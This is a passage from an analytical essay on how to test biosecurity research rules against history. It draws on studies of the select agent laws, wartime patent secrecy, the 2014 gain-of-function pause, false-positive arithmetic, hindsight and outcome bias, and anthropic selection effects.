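| *Klebsiella* (unrestricted) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a paper on *Klebsiella* also rose by about half, although the laws didn't cover that bacterium. Dividing the other increases by this one leaves a factor of roughly 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. The rise seen for *Klebsiella* therefore accounts for a good part of the Ebola result and much less of the anthrax result.

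The obvious rival explanation is the increase in funding. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* points out that the Bush administration raised funding for research on possible bioweapons in the same period. If scientists published more anthrax papers each year and each paper cost 5.7 times as much, funding must have grown more than 5.7-fold. If the number of papers doubled, funding must have grown more than elevenfold. No field can absorb that much money efficiently in a few years, because new grants pay for buildings, equipment and people who haven't yet learned the work, and papers follow years later. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't correct for this unless *Klebsiella* funding jumped in the same way, which is unlikely for a microbe that few people feared as a weapon.

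Morse adds other possibilities. The type of research may have changed, laboratory animals became more expensive, animal tests in high containment cost a great deal, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. He had reasons to be sympathetic to the rules, since he worked at the CDC, which helps to run them, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the original version. His objections are still sensible, and he reports that Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft.

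The rules alone also don't easily explain the difference between the two organisms, because they treated all listed agents alike for most of the period. Anthrax research may have done worse because its funding rose more after the anthrax letters of 2001. Or the rules may have added less to the cost of Ebola research because it already took place in the most secure laboratories. The published figures fit either explanation.

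Interviews show the burden more directly. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists said their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money was being spent on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army institute, said that her clearance to enter the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998, but newcomers now needed six to nine months to enter any containment laboratory. Her institute also had to follow the Army's own rules, so the delays can't all be blamed on the two laws. She had also been waiting nine months for a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier.

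Accounts conflict on foreign collaboration. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited joint work between US and foreign scientists, and Grant's article applies this to both anthrax and Ebola. According to Morse, the study found a decline in such work for anthrax but not for Ebola. The study also found that many new researchers entered the restricted fields and many soon left, though Morse suggests that some of those who left may have been students who changed subject after finishing their degrees.

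The laws added checks and paperwork but did not ban the research, and the government paid scientists generously to continue it. The study therefore provides evidence about how much a burdensome rule adds to the cost of each paper, but little evidence about what happens when a rule forbids a line of work.

### Wartime secrecy orders on patents

Secrecy orders on patents are closer to a hazard-proximity rule. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the more than 11,000 orders issued during the Second World War, about one for every 25 applications. One reviewer said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the information could be useful to the enemy, which is a function-based rule with a low threshold.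 Inventors had no right of appeal, and those who broke an order risked two years in prison.

Officials then cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945. This gave Gross something close to an experiment, because an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with other patents in the same technical class and filing year, and looked at how the gap between them changed with the length of secrecy. Secrecy delayed approval of applications filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years and had no significant effect on those filed in 1945.

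Long secrecy reduced later work that built on an invention. Among inventors without a contract from the main wartime research agency, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive any later citation than those from 1940, which were kept secret for longer. Patents that officials had reviewed and then released showed no such pattern, which suggests that the secrecy was responsible rather than the review. The pattern was also absent among patents of the agency's contractors, who could sometimes get permission to share their inventions with approved people.

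Gross calls the result a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions. The gap was largest in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so later inventors seem to have picked up the secret ideas once they could read them. Product catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont show a similar delay. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from other patents.

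Companies that had received many orders in a field were less likely to patent in it again, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without a government customer. Gross can't be sure whether these companies stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. He thinks it more likely that they stopped inventing, because large companies would have found it easier than small ones to switch to trade secrets.

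Two of his findings matter particularly for landmark discoveries. Secret patents later received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year, so the officials were picking out unusually important inventions. Counting blocked results would therefore understate the loss, and the same might be true under a rule based on citation distance. But long secrecy appeared to affect mainly whether a patent got its first one or two citations, with no detectable effect on whether it became highly cited. Important inventions may eventually have been recognized despite the secrecy, or there may have been too few of them to detect a difference.

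The secrecy orders also seem to have kept inventions secret. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. If discovery is inevitable, outsiders might have reinvented the same things sooner. The evidence doesn't settle whether they did, because an outsider might have used a different name, and an American who applied for a patent on the same invention would probably have received a secrecy order too.

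Gross left out the patents from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret after 1945. His results therefore cover temporary secrecy for radar, synthetic rubber and similar inventions, but not the research closest to the worst weapon of the time.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The US funding pause began in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It covered experiments that scientists could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air between mammals. The government also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and case-by-case review took its place.

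Of the cases in this section, the pause most closely resembles an outcome-based rule. It lasted a little over three years, which is a natural first estimate of the delay for a project that waited and then resumed. Some projects didn't wait that long. Ordinary MERS virus doesn't make mice ill, so scientists were adapting it to mice to test vaccines and drugs, and NIH soon exempted some of this work. Other projects may have lost more than three years, because a laboratory can't keep a team together indefinitely without money.

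The effect of the pause is hard to measure. The pause affected few projects, and the scientists whose work continued are a poor comparison because officials had chosen to exempt them. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could also carry on, which would have shortened any delay for science as a whole. Counting papers before and after 2014 would show whether the affected laboratories published less, but not what the missing experiments would have found.

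### Laboratories that gave up

The best attempt to find out what scientists abandoned under biosecurity rules is *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, a 2018 project by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and its partners. It examined the select agent rules and the US policies on dual-use research of concern. The team talked to researchers, safety officers, public health and veterinary laboratories, drug developers and local officials, then traced each direct cost, such as a new alarm system, to its indirect effects, such as a cancelled project or a lost trainee.

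Many laboratories let their select agent registration lapse after the government updated the rules in 2005, and others withdrew after 2012. Security equipment cost about as much to maintain as to buy. Checking one person for access to the most dangerous agents could cost over $2,000. Background investigations took up to a few months for Americans and much longer for foreigners, so some laboratories stopped hiring foreign staff for this work. Several institutions cut back or ended their programmes for visiting scientists, which had been a way to learn the techniques.

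Companies that develop drugs and vaccines usually paid contractors to do the restricted experiments, and the contractors passed the cost on to the government. But veterinary laboratories, which were about 40 years old on average, paid most of their infrastructure costs themselves, and several gave up their registration or their work with the most dangerous agents.

Berger and colleagues did not try to put numbers on these losses, writing that "little, if any, quantitative data exist" on indirect effects such as lost scientific knowledge. They had spoken to a limited number of people and couldn't say how common each problem was. They also noted that most earlier studies failed to separate the effect of the rules from changes in funding and publishing standards, a weakness Morse also found in the anthrax figures.

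### From a field's average to one discovery

All these studies measure averages over thousands of papers or patents, while a retrospective test concerns a handful of extraordinary results. A field can lose a tenth of its papers without losing a landmark, or it can lose only one paper and that paper can be the landmark. A tester can't work out which would have happened from the average cost of an anthrax paper.

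The averages are more useful for a discovery that depends on many ordinary steps. Suppose a landmark needs five results in a row, and a rule has an independent one-in-20 chance of blocking each. The chance that all five pass is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If each block causes an expected delay of 4.4 years and nobody can make up lost time, the expected delay to the landmark is 5 × 0.05 × 4.4, or 1.1 years. With 13 such steps, the chance of avoiding any block falls to about half. A tester who knows how often a rule blocks ordinary work can do this calculation without guessing which step was brilliant.

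The effect on small institutions may matter more than the average effect. Students did some of the early work behind PCR, and a company that sold yoghurt cultures showed what CRISPR does. None of them had much reason to maintain a biosecurity office. If burdensome rules mostly drive out people like these, a field's total output could decline little while unexpected discoveries become less likely. No one has tested this, and the reverse is possible, since large laboratories made several of the other discoveries.

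Scientists who leave a restricted field don't stop working. Berger and colleagues heard that delays could push researchers towards unregulated subjects, and some of those researchers presumably made discoveries there that they would otherwise have missed. A full account of the loss would subtract those discoveries. Ishino's group chose PCR over CRISPR without regulatory pressure, and produced a better enzyme. A historian who knew only about the enzyme would have no reason to think that anything had been lost.

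## Counting missed dangers as well as lost discoveries

Anthrax papers that cost more to produce, delayed inventions and abandoned laboratories all count against a rule. Its benefit would be to prevent someone from building a weapon by keeping the necessary knowledge from them, but a test that uses only landmark discoveries can't measure that. At best, a rule blocks none of those discoveries and gets the same score as having no rule, so the test can never show that a rule is better than none.

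### Lists of successes and lists of failures

A blog post, *Perils part 3, The Tyranny of Safety* (2010), lists 23 achievements, from the aeroplane to X-rays, and concludes that the precautionary principle would not have allowed nearly all of them. The survey that *spiked* ran in 2003 also asked only about losses. O'Neill (2004), in *More sorry than safe*, quotes the pathologist Colin Berry, who thinks the world would lack radiotherapy and X-rays if Marie Curie had been under pressure to be cautious. None of them considers what harm precaution might have prevented. Tudge gave an example of such harm in his reply to the survey, suggesting that precaution might have stopped miners from polluting major rivers with mercury.

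Most of the 23 entries have little to do with weapons. The exceptions include knives, chlorine (which armies have used as a poison gas), the periodic table (which helps people make explosives), Newton's laws of motion (which helped gunners aim) and nuclear research (which led to the atomic bomb). The post gives a poor reason for listing NMR imaging under nuclear research. It argues that the dangers of radiation, which killed Curie, would have led to a ban on nuclear research and therefore on NMR, but NMR doesn't use the kind of radiation that harmed her.

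The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) has the opposite fault, because all its cases are false negatives, hazards that authorities were slow to control. According to Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), a hostile review, the 14 case histories include asbestos, damage to the ozone layer and radiation. The agency concludes that regulators must balance the harm of being too restrictive against the harm of being too permissive. But its cases show only the second kind of harm, so a rule that blocked everything would get all of them right.

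Radiation therefore appears in a book about missed dangers, while X-rays appear on the critics' lists of triumphs. Both choices are reasonable, since X-rays killed some early researchers and doctors could hardly do without them now. In a survey answer quoted by BikeBiz, the patent analyst Joe Kaplinsky named America as the most important discovery that caution would have prevented. The people who already lived there might have counted Columbus's voyage as a missed danger.

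A tester has to decide what counts as a landmark or a danger before choosing any cases, and has to allow a result to count as both. A fair test needs landmarks, dangerous results that the rule should have caught, and ordinary research that led to neither.

### Three dangerous results

Nuclear fission, nerve agents and the 2001 mousepox experiment are obvious candidates for the dangerous group. For each, the tester has to ask whether a reviewer could have seen the danger in time.

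The discovery of fission was a surprise. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found a much lighter element in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Nobody reviewing the plan for the experiment would have had a reason to object. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that heavy nuclei bombarded with neutrons might break into large pieces, but physicists ignored her.

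By early 1939 many physicists could see the danger, but fission was no longer a secret. A rule could still have held back the later measurements of how many neutrons fission releases. Szilard tried to keep those measurements from being published, but failed because French physicists would not join him.

The first nerve agent came out of a search for better insecticides. In late 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, made a compound that killed insects very effectively. He soon learned from a slight exposure in the laboratory that it was also dangerous to people. A reviewer of his plan would have known that he was looking for poisons, but that was true of all insecticide research. Two Berlin chemists had reported in 1932 that related compounds made them ill, so an alert reviewer might at least have asked questions.

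Once Schrader had the compound, the danger was obvious, and a 1935 decree in Germany already required inventors to report anything of possible military use. Schrader reported his discovery, and the army secretly developed it as a weapon.

The decree identified research that was close to a weapon, but the government that received the reports wanted the weapon. A tester who records only whether a rule would have flagged a result would count the nerve agents as a success for the decree. The tester also has to ask who would have learned of the result and what they would have done with it.

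The mousepox plan described a way to make mice infertile. Some immunologists argued afterwards that earlier experiments had made the deadly result predictable, so a verdict on the plan depends on how much the imagined reviewer knows. Anyone who read the finished paper could have seen the danger. But mousepox doesn't infect people, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used the finding to cause harm. The experiment counts as dangerous only because a similar change might work in a human virus. Vaccine developers also learned of a weakness from the paper, so some biologists would count its publication as a benefit.

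The verdicts in the table are interpretations of these histories, not findings from a published test.

| Result | Danger visible in the plan? | Danger visible in the result? | Would blocking publication have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nerve agent, 1936 | Partly | Yes | No, secrecy suited the weapons programme |
| Nuclear fission, 1938 | No | Only after further analysis | Doubtful, since a group in Paris was studying the same reactions |
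| Mousepox, 2001 | Disputed | Yes | Possibly, for a time |

A rule that judged only plans would probably have missed fission and might well have missed the other two. A wider rule could have caught them by banning all research on neutrons or insecticides, but the neutron ban would also have covered much of the physics surrounding NMR.

Choosing dangerous cases from history also introduces a bias, because dangers usually become famous when no rule stops them. Fermi's withheld measurement on carbon is one of the few known results that secrecy may have kept from a weapon-maker. Others may still be secret, and leaving them out would make rules look less useful than they are.

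There are some dangers that no reviewer can foresee. Prospect's reviewer notes that the damage chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, did to the ozone layer came as a complete surprise, and adds that many unforeseen consequences have been good, as when Fleming's carelessness led him to penicillin. Ignorance of the consequences is therefore a weak reason to block a result, since they may be beneficial as well as harmful.

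### Why most blocks would be mistakes

Most research leads to neither a landmark discovery nor a weapon, so how often a rule is wrong depends largely on how it treats this ordinary research. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 results are dangerous, and that a rule catches eight of them but wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 500.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
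| Blocked | 8 | about 500 | about 508 |
| Allowed | 2 | about 9,490 | about 9,492 |

Only eight of the 508 blocks are right, or 1.6 per cent, even though the rule catches 80 per cent of the dangerous results and correctly allows 95 per cent of the harmless ones. Harmless results outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more wrong blocks than right ones. For half its blocks to be right, the rule could wrongly block only about one harmless result in 1,250. If dangerous results were ten times as common and the error rates stayed the same, about 14 per cent of the blocks would be right.

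A rule can be wrong nearly every time and still be worth having. Let H be the average harm that the rule averts by blocking a dangerous result, and L the average loss when it blocks a harmless one. The rule does more good than harm if:

8H > 500L

So H must be more than about 62 times L. A rule that prevented even one devastating attack might easily meet that condition.

The US response to swine flu in 1976 was a false alarm that can be defended in this way. Hansen and Tickner report that a new strain made 12 soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The 1968 influenza pandemic, however, had cost the United States about $3.9 billion, roughly 29 times as much. On money alone, the programme was worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-29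 chance of preventing a similar loss. This calculation leaves out the deaths the programme caused and those a pandemic would have caused.

L is hard to estimate because it is an average that includes landmarks. Suppose that five of the 9,990 harmless results are landmarks. If the rule blocks them at the same 5 per cent rate, it will block a quarter of a landmark on average. If a landmark is worth 10,000 ordinary results, the expected loss from blocked landmarks is 2,500 ordinary results, five times the loss from all the other blocks. Gross found that wartime secrecy orders applied to unusually important patents, so the rate for landmarks could be higher than 5 per cent.

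A review before any ban would reduce mistakes. Suppose reviewers examine the 508 flagged results, confirm 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the harmless ones. They would ban about seven dangerous results and 25 harmless ones, so about 22 per cent of the bans would be right. The review would only delay the other 475 or so harmless projects. But a review helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes from the initial screen. If both react to the same alarming words, as some AI filters seem to, the review will correct few errors.

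A tester could estimate these rates without judging 10,000 papers, by measuring the rule's error rate on the known dangerous results and on a few hundred papers drawn at random from journals of the same years. The tester would then weight each error rate by how common that kind of result is in research. These weights are hard to set because nobody knows what share of research is dangerous.

The US National Academies asked life scientists in a survey whether they considered their research dual-use, whether it involved select agents, and whether it fell into any of seven categories of worrying experiments. Their answers can indicate how much research a rule would flag, but not how much of it is dangerous. Some respondents had dropped projects, ended collaborations or withheld results because of their own concerns, although no rule required it. Comparing research before and after a rule could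 miss these losses or wrongly attribute them to the rule.

### How little five landmarks prove

Suppose that a rule blocks none of the five landmarks. Let p be its true blocking rate for discoveries of this kind. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that all five pass is (1 − p)⁵. The usual 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

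A rule that blocks 45 per cent of landmark discoveries would still pass all five tests about one time in 20. Five passes are good evidence against a blocking rate of 80 per cent, but not enough to distinguish a harmless rule from one that would have stopped a third of modern biology's great discoveries.

More cases lower the limit slowly.

| Discoveries tested, none blocked | Highest blocking rate not ruled out |
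|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The narrow reading of the July 2026 funding ban allowed all 13 steps in the histories of PCR, CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. That does not really justify the 21 per cent limit, because the steps within one history resemble each other. The five landmarks are also related. Recombinant DNA, PCR and CRISPR are all methods of handling DNA, so a rule that allows one will probably allow the others. Five related cases provide less evidence than five independent ones, so the true limit is probably above 45 per cent.

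Critics of rules face the same difficulty. If a rule blocks one of the five, its true blocking rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 66 per cent, using the same 5 per cent standard at each end. One blocked landmark shows that the rule can do great damage, but not that it would do so often.

The dangerous group is even smaller. A rule that caught all three cases, fission, the nerve agents and the mousepox result, could still have a true catch rate as low as 37 per cent.

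All these limits assume a random sample of cases, but people choose famous discoveries to make a point. Someone who suspects a rule will block CRISPR is more likely to include CRISPR. A tester could avoid this by fixing the list before reading the rule. For example, the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine over 60 years would supply about 180 discoveries. If a rule blocked none of them, the limit would fall below 2 per cent. However, related prizes would weaken the result, and the sample would still contain only successes.

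### Why two exercises on precaution disagree

The *spiked* survey produced a long list of things that precaution would have prevented. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted four as genuine. The two results mostly measure different things, though they seem to contradict each other.

Hansen and Tickner studied real regulation rather than the imaginary bans in the survey. Their work began with a gap in the 2001 volume, whose editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. A few works supplied most of the 88 cases. According to the later chapter, the team checked each case against international scientific reviews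 where these existed, and otherwise against national reviews or journal articles.

They sorted the rejected cases into five categories.

| Category | Example | Why Hansen and Tickner rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Acid rain | It had damaged some sensitive forests |
| The jury is still out | Mobile phones | Too little evidence about long-term use |
| Unregulated alarm | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism | No authority restricted the vaccine |
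| Too narrow a definition of risk | Nuclear power | Critics had ignored waste and cost |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Nitrites in cured meat | A ban could have led to more food poisoning, and regulators only limited their use |

The nuclear case shows that a list of losses blamed on precaution can wrongly include things that companies were already giving up for other reasons. Critics blamed the halt in building American nuclear plants on precaution after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But by September 1974 utilities had already delayed 57 of the 191 plants they had planned or begun, and Hansen and Tickner attribute the decline largely to rising costs and weaker demand for electricity.

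Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5 per cent, were false alarms, but this is not the error rate of precaution, because the 88 are accusations that critics happened to publish, not a sample of regulations. The result also depends heavily on the third of cases that remain unsettled. If all of those turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33, or 38 per cent of the total.

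The standard of proof is hard to meet. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. Cambridge Network's *The perils of precaution* questions how some cases were sorted and objects to listing GM crops, Teflon and the MMR vaccine as unsettled. The objection is partly misplaced for MMR, because Hansen and Tickner treat it as an unregulated alarm and accept that the evidence does not support a link with autism.

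Most of what the survey was about falls outside their definition of a false alarm, because research that nobody did leaves no evidence that the suspected risk was absent. None of the four accepted cases involved restricting research either. Officials put a warning label on saccharin, vaccinated people against swine flu, were slow to approve food irradiation, and told farmers to plant more maize.

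The two sides also define a mistake differently. Hansen and Tickner ask whether the risk was real, while the critics ask whether the technology was worth the risk. The answers can differ sharply, as with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. According to *Perils part 3*, the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999 because of a link with bowel obstruction, which NIH scientists later estimated at one extra case per 32,000 infants vaccinated. Rotavirus was killing about 600,000 children a year, and no other vaccine was available for five years.

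The post says that the decision "killed millions of children". This is probably too high, because about three million children died of the disease in those five years and the vaccine would have had to reach and protect most of them. But if the vaccine would have saved only a tenth of them, withdrawing it led to about 300,000 deaths. The withdrawal would not count as a false positive under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because the company acted voluntarily and the risk may well have been real.

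Hazard-proximity rules usually raise the same problem as RotaShield, because the risk they guard against is often real. PCR, for example, does make it easier to build a virus. A regulator who banned it for that reason would have been right about the hazard, so the ban would not count as a false positive under Hansen and Tickner's definition, no matter how many patients went undiagnosed. For a rule about weapons knowledge, false positives must also include research whose benefits outweigh a real danger, so the tester must estimate both the benefits and the danger.

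Hansen and Tickner also write that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their evidence can't support that comparison, because the editors of the 2001 volume chose its cases for early warnings that were ignored, while the four false positives are those left after a strict screening of other people's complaints. To compare the two kinds of error, researchers would have to start with one set of early warnings, including those that regulators ignored, and follow each until the evidence showed whether the danger was real.

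## How hindsight distorts the verdict

Even when the sample of cases is fair, the people judging them know how each one turned out. A tester who asks whether a reviewer in 1985 would have blocked PCR can't forget that hospitals now use it, or that biologists later used it to help rebuild dangerous viruses. Psychologists have found that such knowledge changes how predictable people think an event was and how sensible they think a decision about it was. In the case of PCR, these two errors can bias a test in opposite directions.

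### Hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff published the standard experiments in 1975. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that paper, he describes giving students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence giving a different ending, so most of these groups read a false one. All the students then estimated from the passage how likely each of the four endings had been.

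In one version, students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons Fischhoff made, students who had read an ending rated it more likely than students who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Asking students to ignore the ending hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 new students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, and the gap was still 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess how students who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. A tester trying to work out what a reviewer thought of PCR in 1985 has much the same task.

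Fischhoff calculated that learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose a reviewer in 1985 would have seen a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1:4, that PCR would help somebody build a virus. A tester thinking of the poliovirus of 2002 might double those odds to 1:2, which is 33 per cent. A rule that blocks at 25 per cent would therefore have passed PCR in 1985 but blocks it in the test. A tester thinking of PCR's good record might instead double the odds of a harmless future from 4:1 to 8:1. The apparent risk then falls to 11 per cent, so a rule that blocks at 15 per cent would have stopped PCR in 1985 but passes it in the test.

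Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed in 1995 how hindsight affects a rule with a numerical threshold. They asked volunteers whether a city should take precautions against a flood, and told them to require precautions if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Of those who did not know what happened, 24 per cent wanted precautions. Of those who knew that a flood had followed, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent not to take them. A warning about hindsight bias reduced that figure only to 56 per cent.

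Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a fairly large gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a gap of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Pinto's 2024 attempt also failed, but the sentence FORRT quotes from it is nearly identical to one in Seda's summary, so the two failures may come from the same data.

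These results leave the size of the effect uncertain for short passages about obscure events. They give less reason to doubt hindsight bias in general. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also called *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers on it, in areas including medical diagnosis, auditing and court cases. They report that the bias grows when people have a good causal story, which makes the outcome seem inevitable. The history of PCR, which runs from a hot spring to a Nobel Prize, is such a story.

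### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician went ahead with a heart operation that promised pain relief and five more years of life, but killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Of the eight students asked whether results should count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

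In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants thought the result should probably or definitely not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. A retrospective test depends on judges accepting that later results are irrelevant to whether a reviewer decided well, and most of these participants did not accept that.

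Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to a blocked discovery, because it concerned options that people had turned down. In one case, a man took $200 instead of an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 15.1 when told the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when told it would have won. Across all such cases the gap was about 5 points, half the gap for results the decision-maker had experienced.

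Because PCR turned out well, outcome bias makes a reviewer who blocks it look foolish, however good the reviewer's reasons were, and makes the rule look worse than it deserves. Hindsight bias can make the same rule look better, because a tester who finds it obvious that PCR would be harmless will assume that the reviewer would have seen this too and approved the work.

Results are still fair evidence for some purposes. Baron and Hershey point out that someone judging a decision can use its results to infer something about what the decision-maker knew, if there is no other way to find out, and can use results to improve estimates of risk over a series of similar decisions. A government could reasonably use the results of 100 projects to decide whether to keep a rule, but it could not fairly use the success of PCR alone to show that one reviewer had been incompetent.

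Besides the threat of lost funding, fear of being blamed later gives reviewers a reason to err towards blocking research. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016) describes how an Italian court in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed about 300 people. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later. A reviewer who blocks a future landmark is usually safe from blame, because nobody finds out what the work would have become.

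### How later knowledge gets into a test

Hindsight can influence a tester before any verdict, for example when listing the weapons to guard against. A tester today would naturally ask whether PCR helps someone build a virus from its published sequence. A reviewer in 1985 would more likely have thought of the natural pathogens that governments had already turned into weapons, and PCR added little to those. Adding "virus built from a sequence" to the list therefore makes the test more likely to block PCR.

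Hindsight also distorts the reconstructed route from a discovery to a weapon. Fischhoff compares working backwards from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards, which hides the wrong turns someone starting at the entrance could have taken. In 1935, for example, a rule based on Leo Szilard's fears would have restricted research on an unworkable form of chain reaction. A tester who works back from the actual bomb will miss these false positives and make the rule look more precise than it would have been.

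Scientists' memories can mislead a tester too. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate how likely various outcomes were for President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A scientist who recalls decades later that everyone saw the promise or danger of a discovery may be making the same mistake. Edward Purcell's admission that he had not foreseen medical imaging is more credible, because hindsight bias would have made him more likely to say that he had.

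Later knowledge can do the most damage when it shapes the wording of the rule. Suppose somebody drafts a rule in 2026, tries it on the five landmark discoveries and adds an exception whenever the rule would have blocked one. The first draft might block any result that could help somebody make a dangerous microbe or weaken people's immunity to one.

| Change to the rule | Landmarks still blocked | What the exception also lets through |
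|---|---|---|
| First draft | Recombinant DNA, PCR, CRISPR, mRNA vaccines | – |
| Exempt general laboratory methods | mRNA vaccines | An easy general method for building viruses |
| Exempt work on material that can't reproduce | None | Weapons that use genetic material without a pathogen |

The final version of the rule allows all five discoveries, but only because its author kept changing it until it did. If a rule written without knowledge of these cases had allowed all five, that would at least cast doubt on a blocking rate above about 45 per cent. This result provides no evidence about the blocking rate, because the author would have added more exceptions if the rule had still blocked any of the five. A rule that blocked everything except these five discoveries would get the same score.

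Official rules can have this problem without anyone intending it. On a narrow reading, the July 2026 US funding ban passes every step in the histories of PCR, CRISPR and mRNA vaccines, but its drafters knew about all three and were unlikely to propose a policy that obviously forbade them. The Fink report's 2004 list of worrying experiments predates both Karikó and Weissman's paper on modified RNA and the CRISPR editing tool. Read narrowly, the list also passes both, because neither experiment changed a pathogen. Those two passes are better evidence than the 13 under the newer policy, although the person interpreting the list still knows how the research turned out.

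### Catastrophes that would leave no testers

If a past discovery had led to human extinction, nobody would be here to run a retrospective test. Anyone who runs one will therefore find that no discovery has yet killed everyone, however dangerous research really is.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this kind of selection makes people underestimate the risk of extreme catastrophes. Their simplest model covers one possible catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption. Let P be the probability that it happens in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity survives if it does. The probability that people who exist today have such a catastrophe in their past is:

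PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the catastrophe had a 50 per cent chance of happening and humanity had a 10 per cent chance of surviving it (Q). The formula gives 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. People who took that figure as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, so we can't use a clean record to estimate the risk of events that nobody could survive.

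The size of the error depends on how lethal the catastrophe is. If humanity had a 99 per cent chance of surviving, the true risk would be only 1.005 times the estimate. On this model, history is a good guide to the risk from weapons that kill millions but leave most people alive. Ćirković and colleagues were also writing mainly about natural hazards, for which scientists often have evidence besides the record of past catastrophes, such as counts of asteroids as well as craters. Scientists have no similar count of the fatal discoveries they have not yet made.

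In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that some catastrophes could never appear in our own past. He denies that this creates a bias like the survivorship bias of judging a risky investment strategy only by the funds still in business.

This calculation shows one way the bias could disappear. Suppose research is equally likely to be risky, with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 10 per cent chance. In either case, humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe. People look back and see no catastrophe. The chance of that history was 0.5 if research is risky and 0.9 if it is fairly safe, so the probability that it is fairly safe rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 / 1.4, or 64 per cent. An observer on another planet who saw the same history would reach the same figure.

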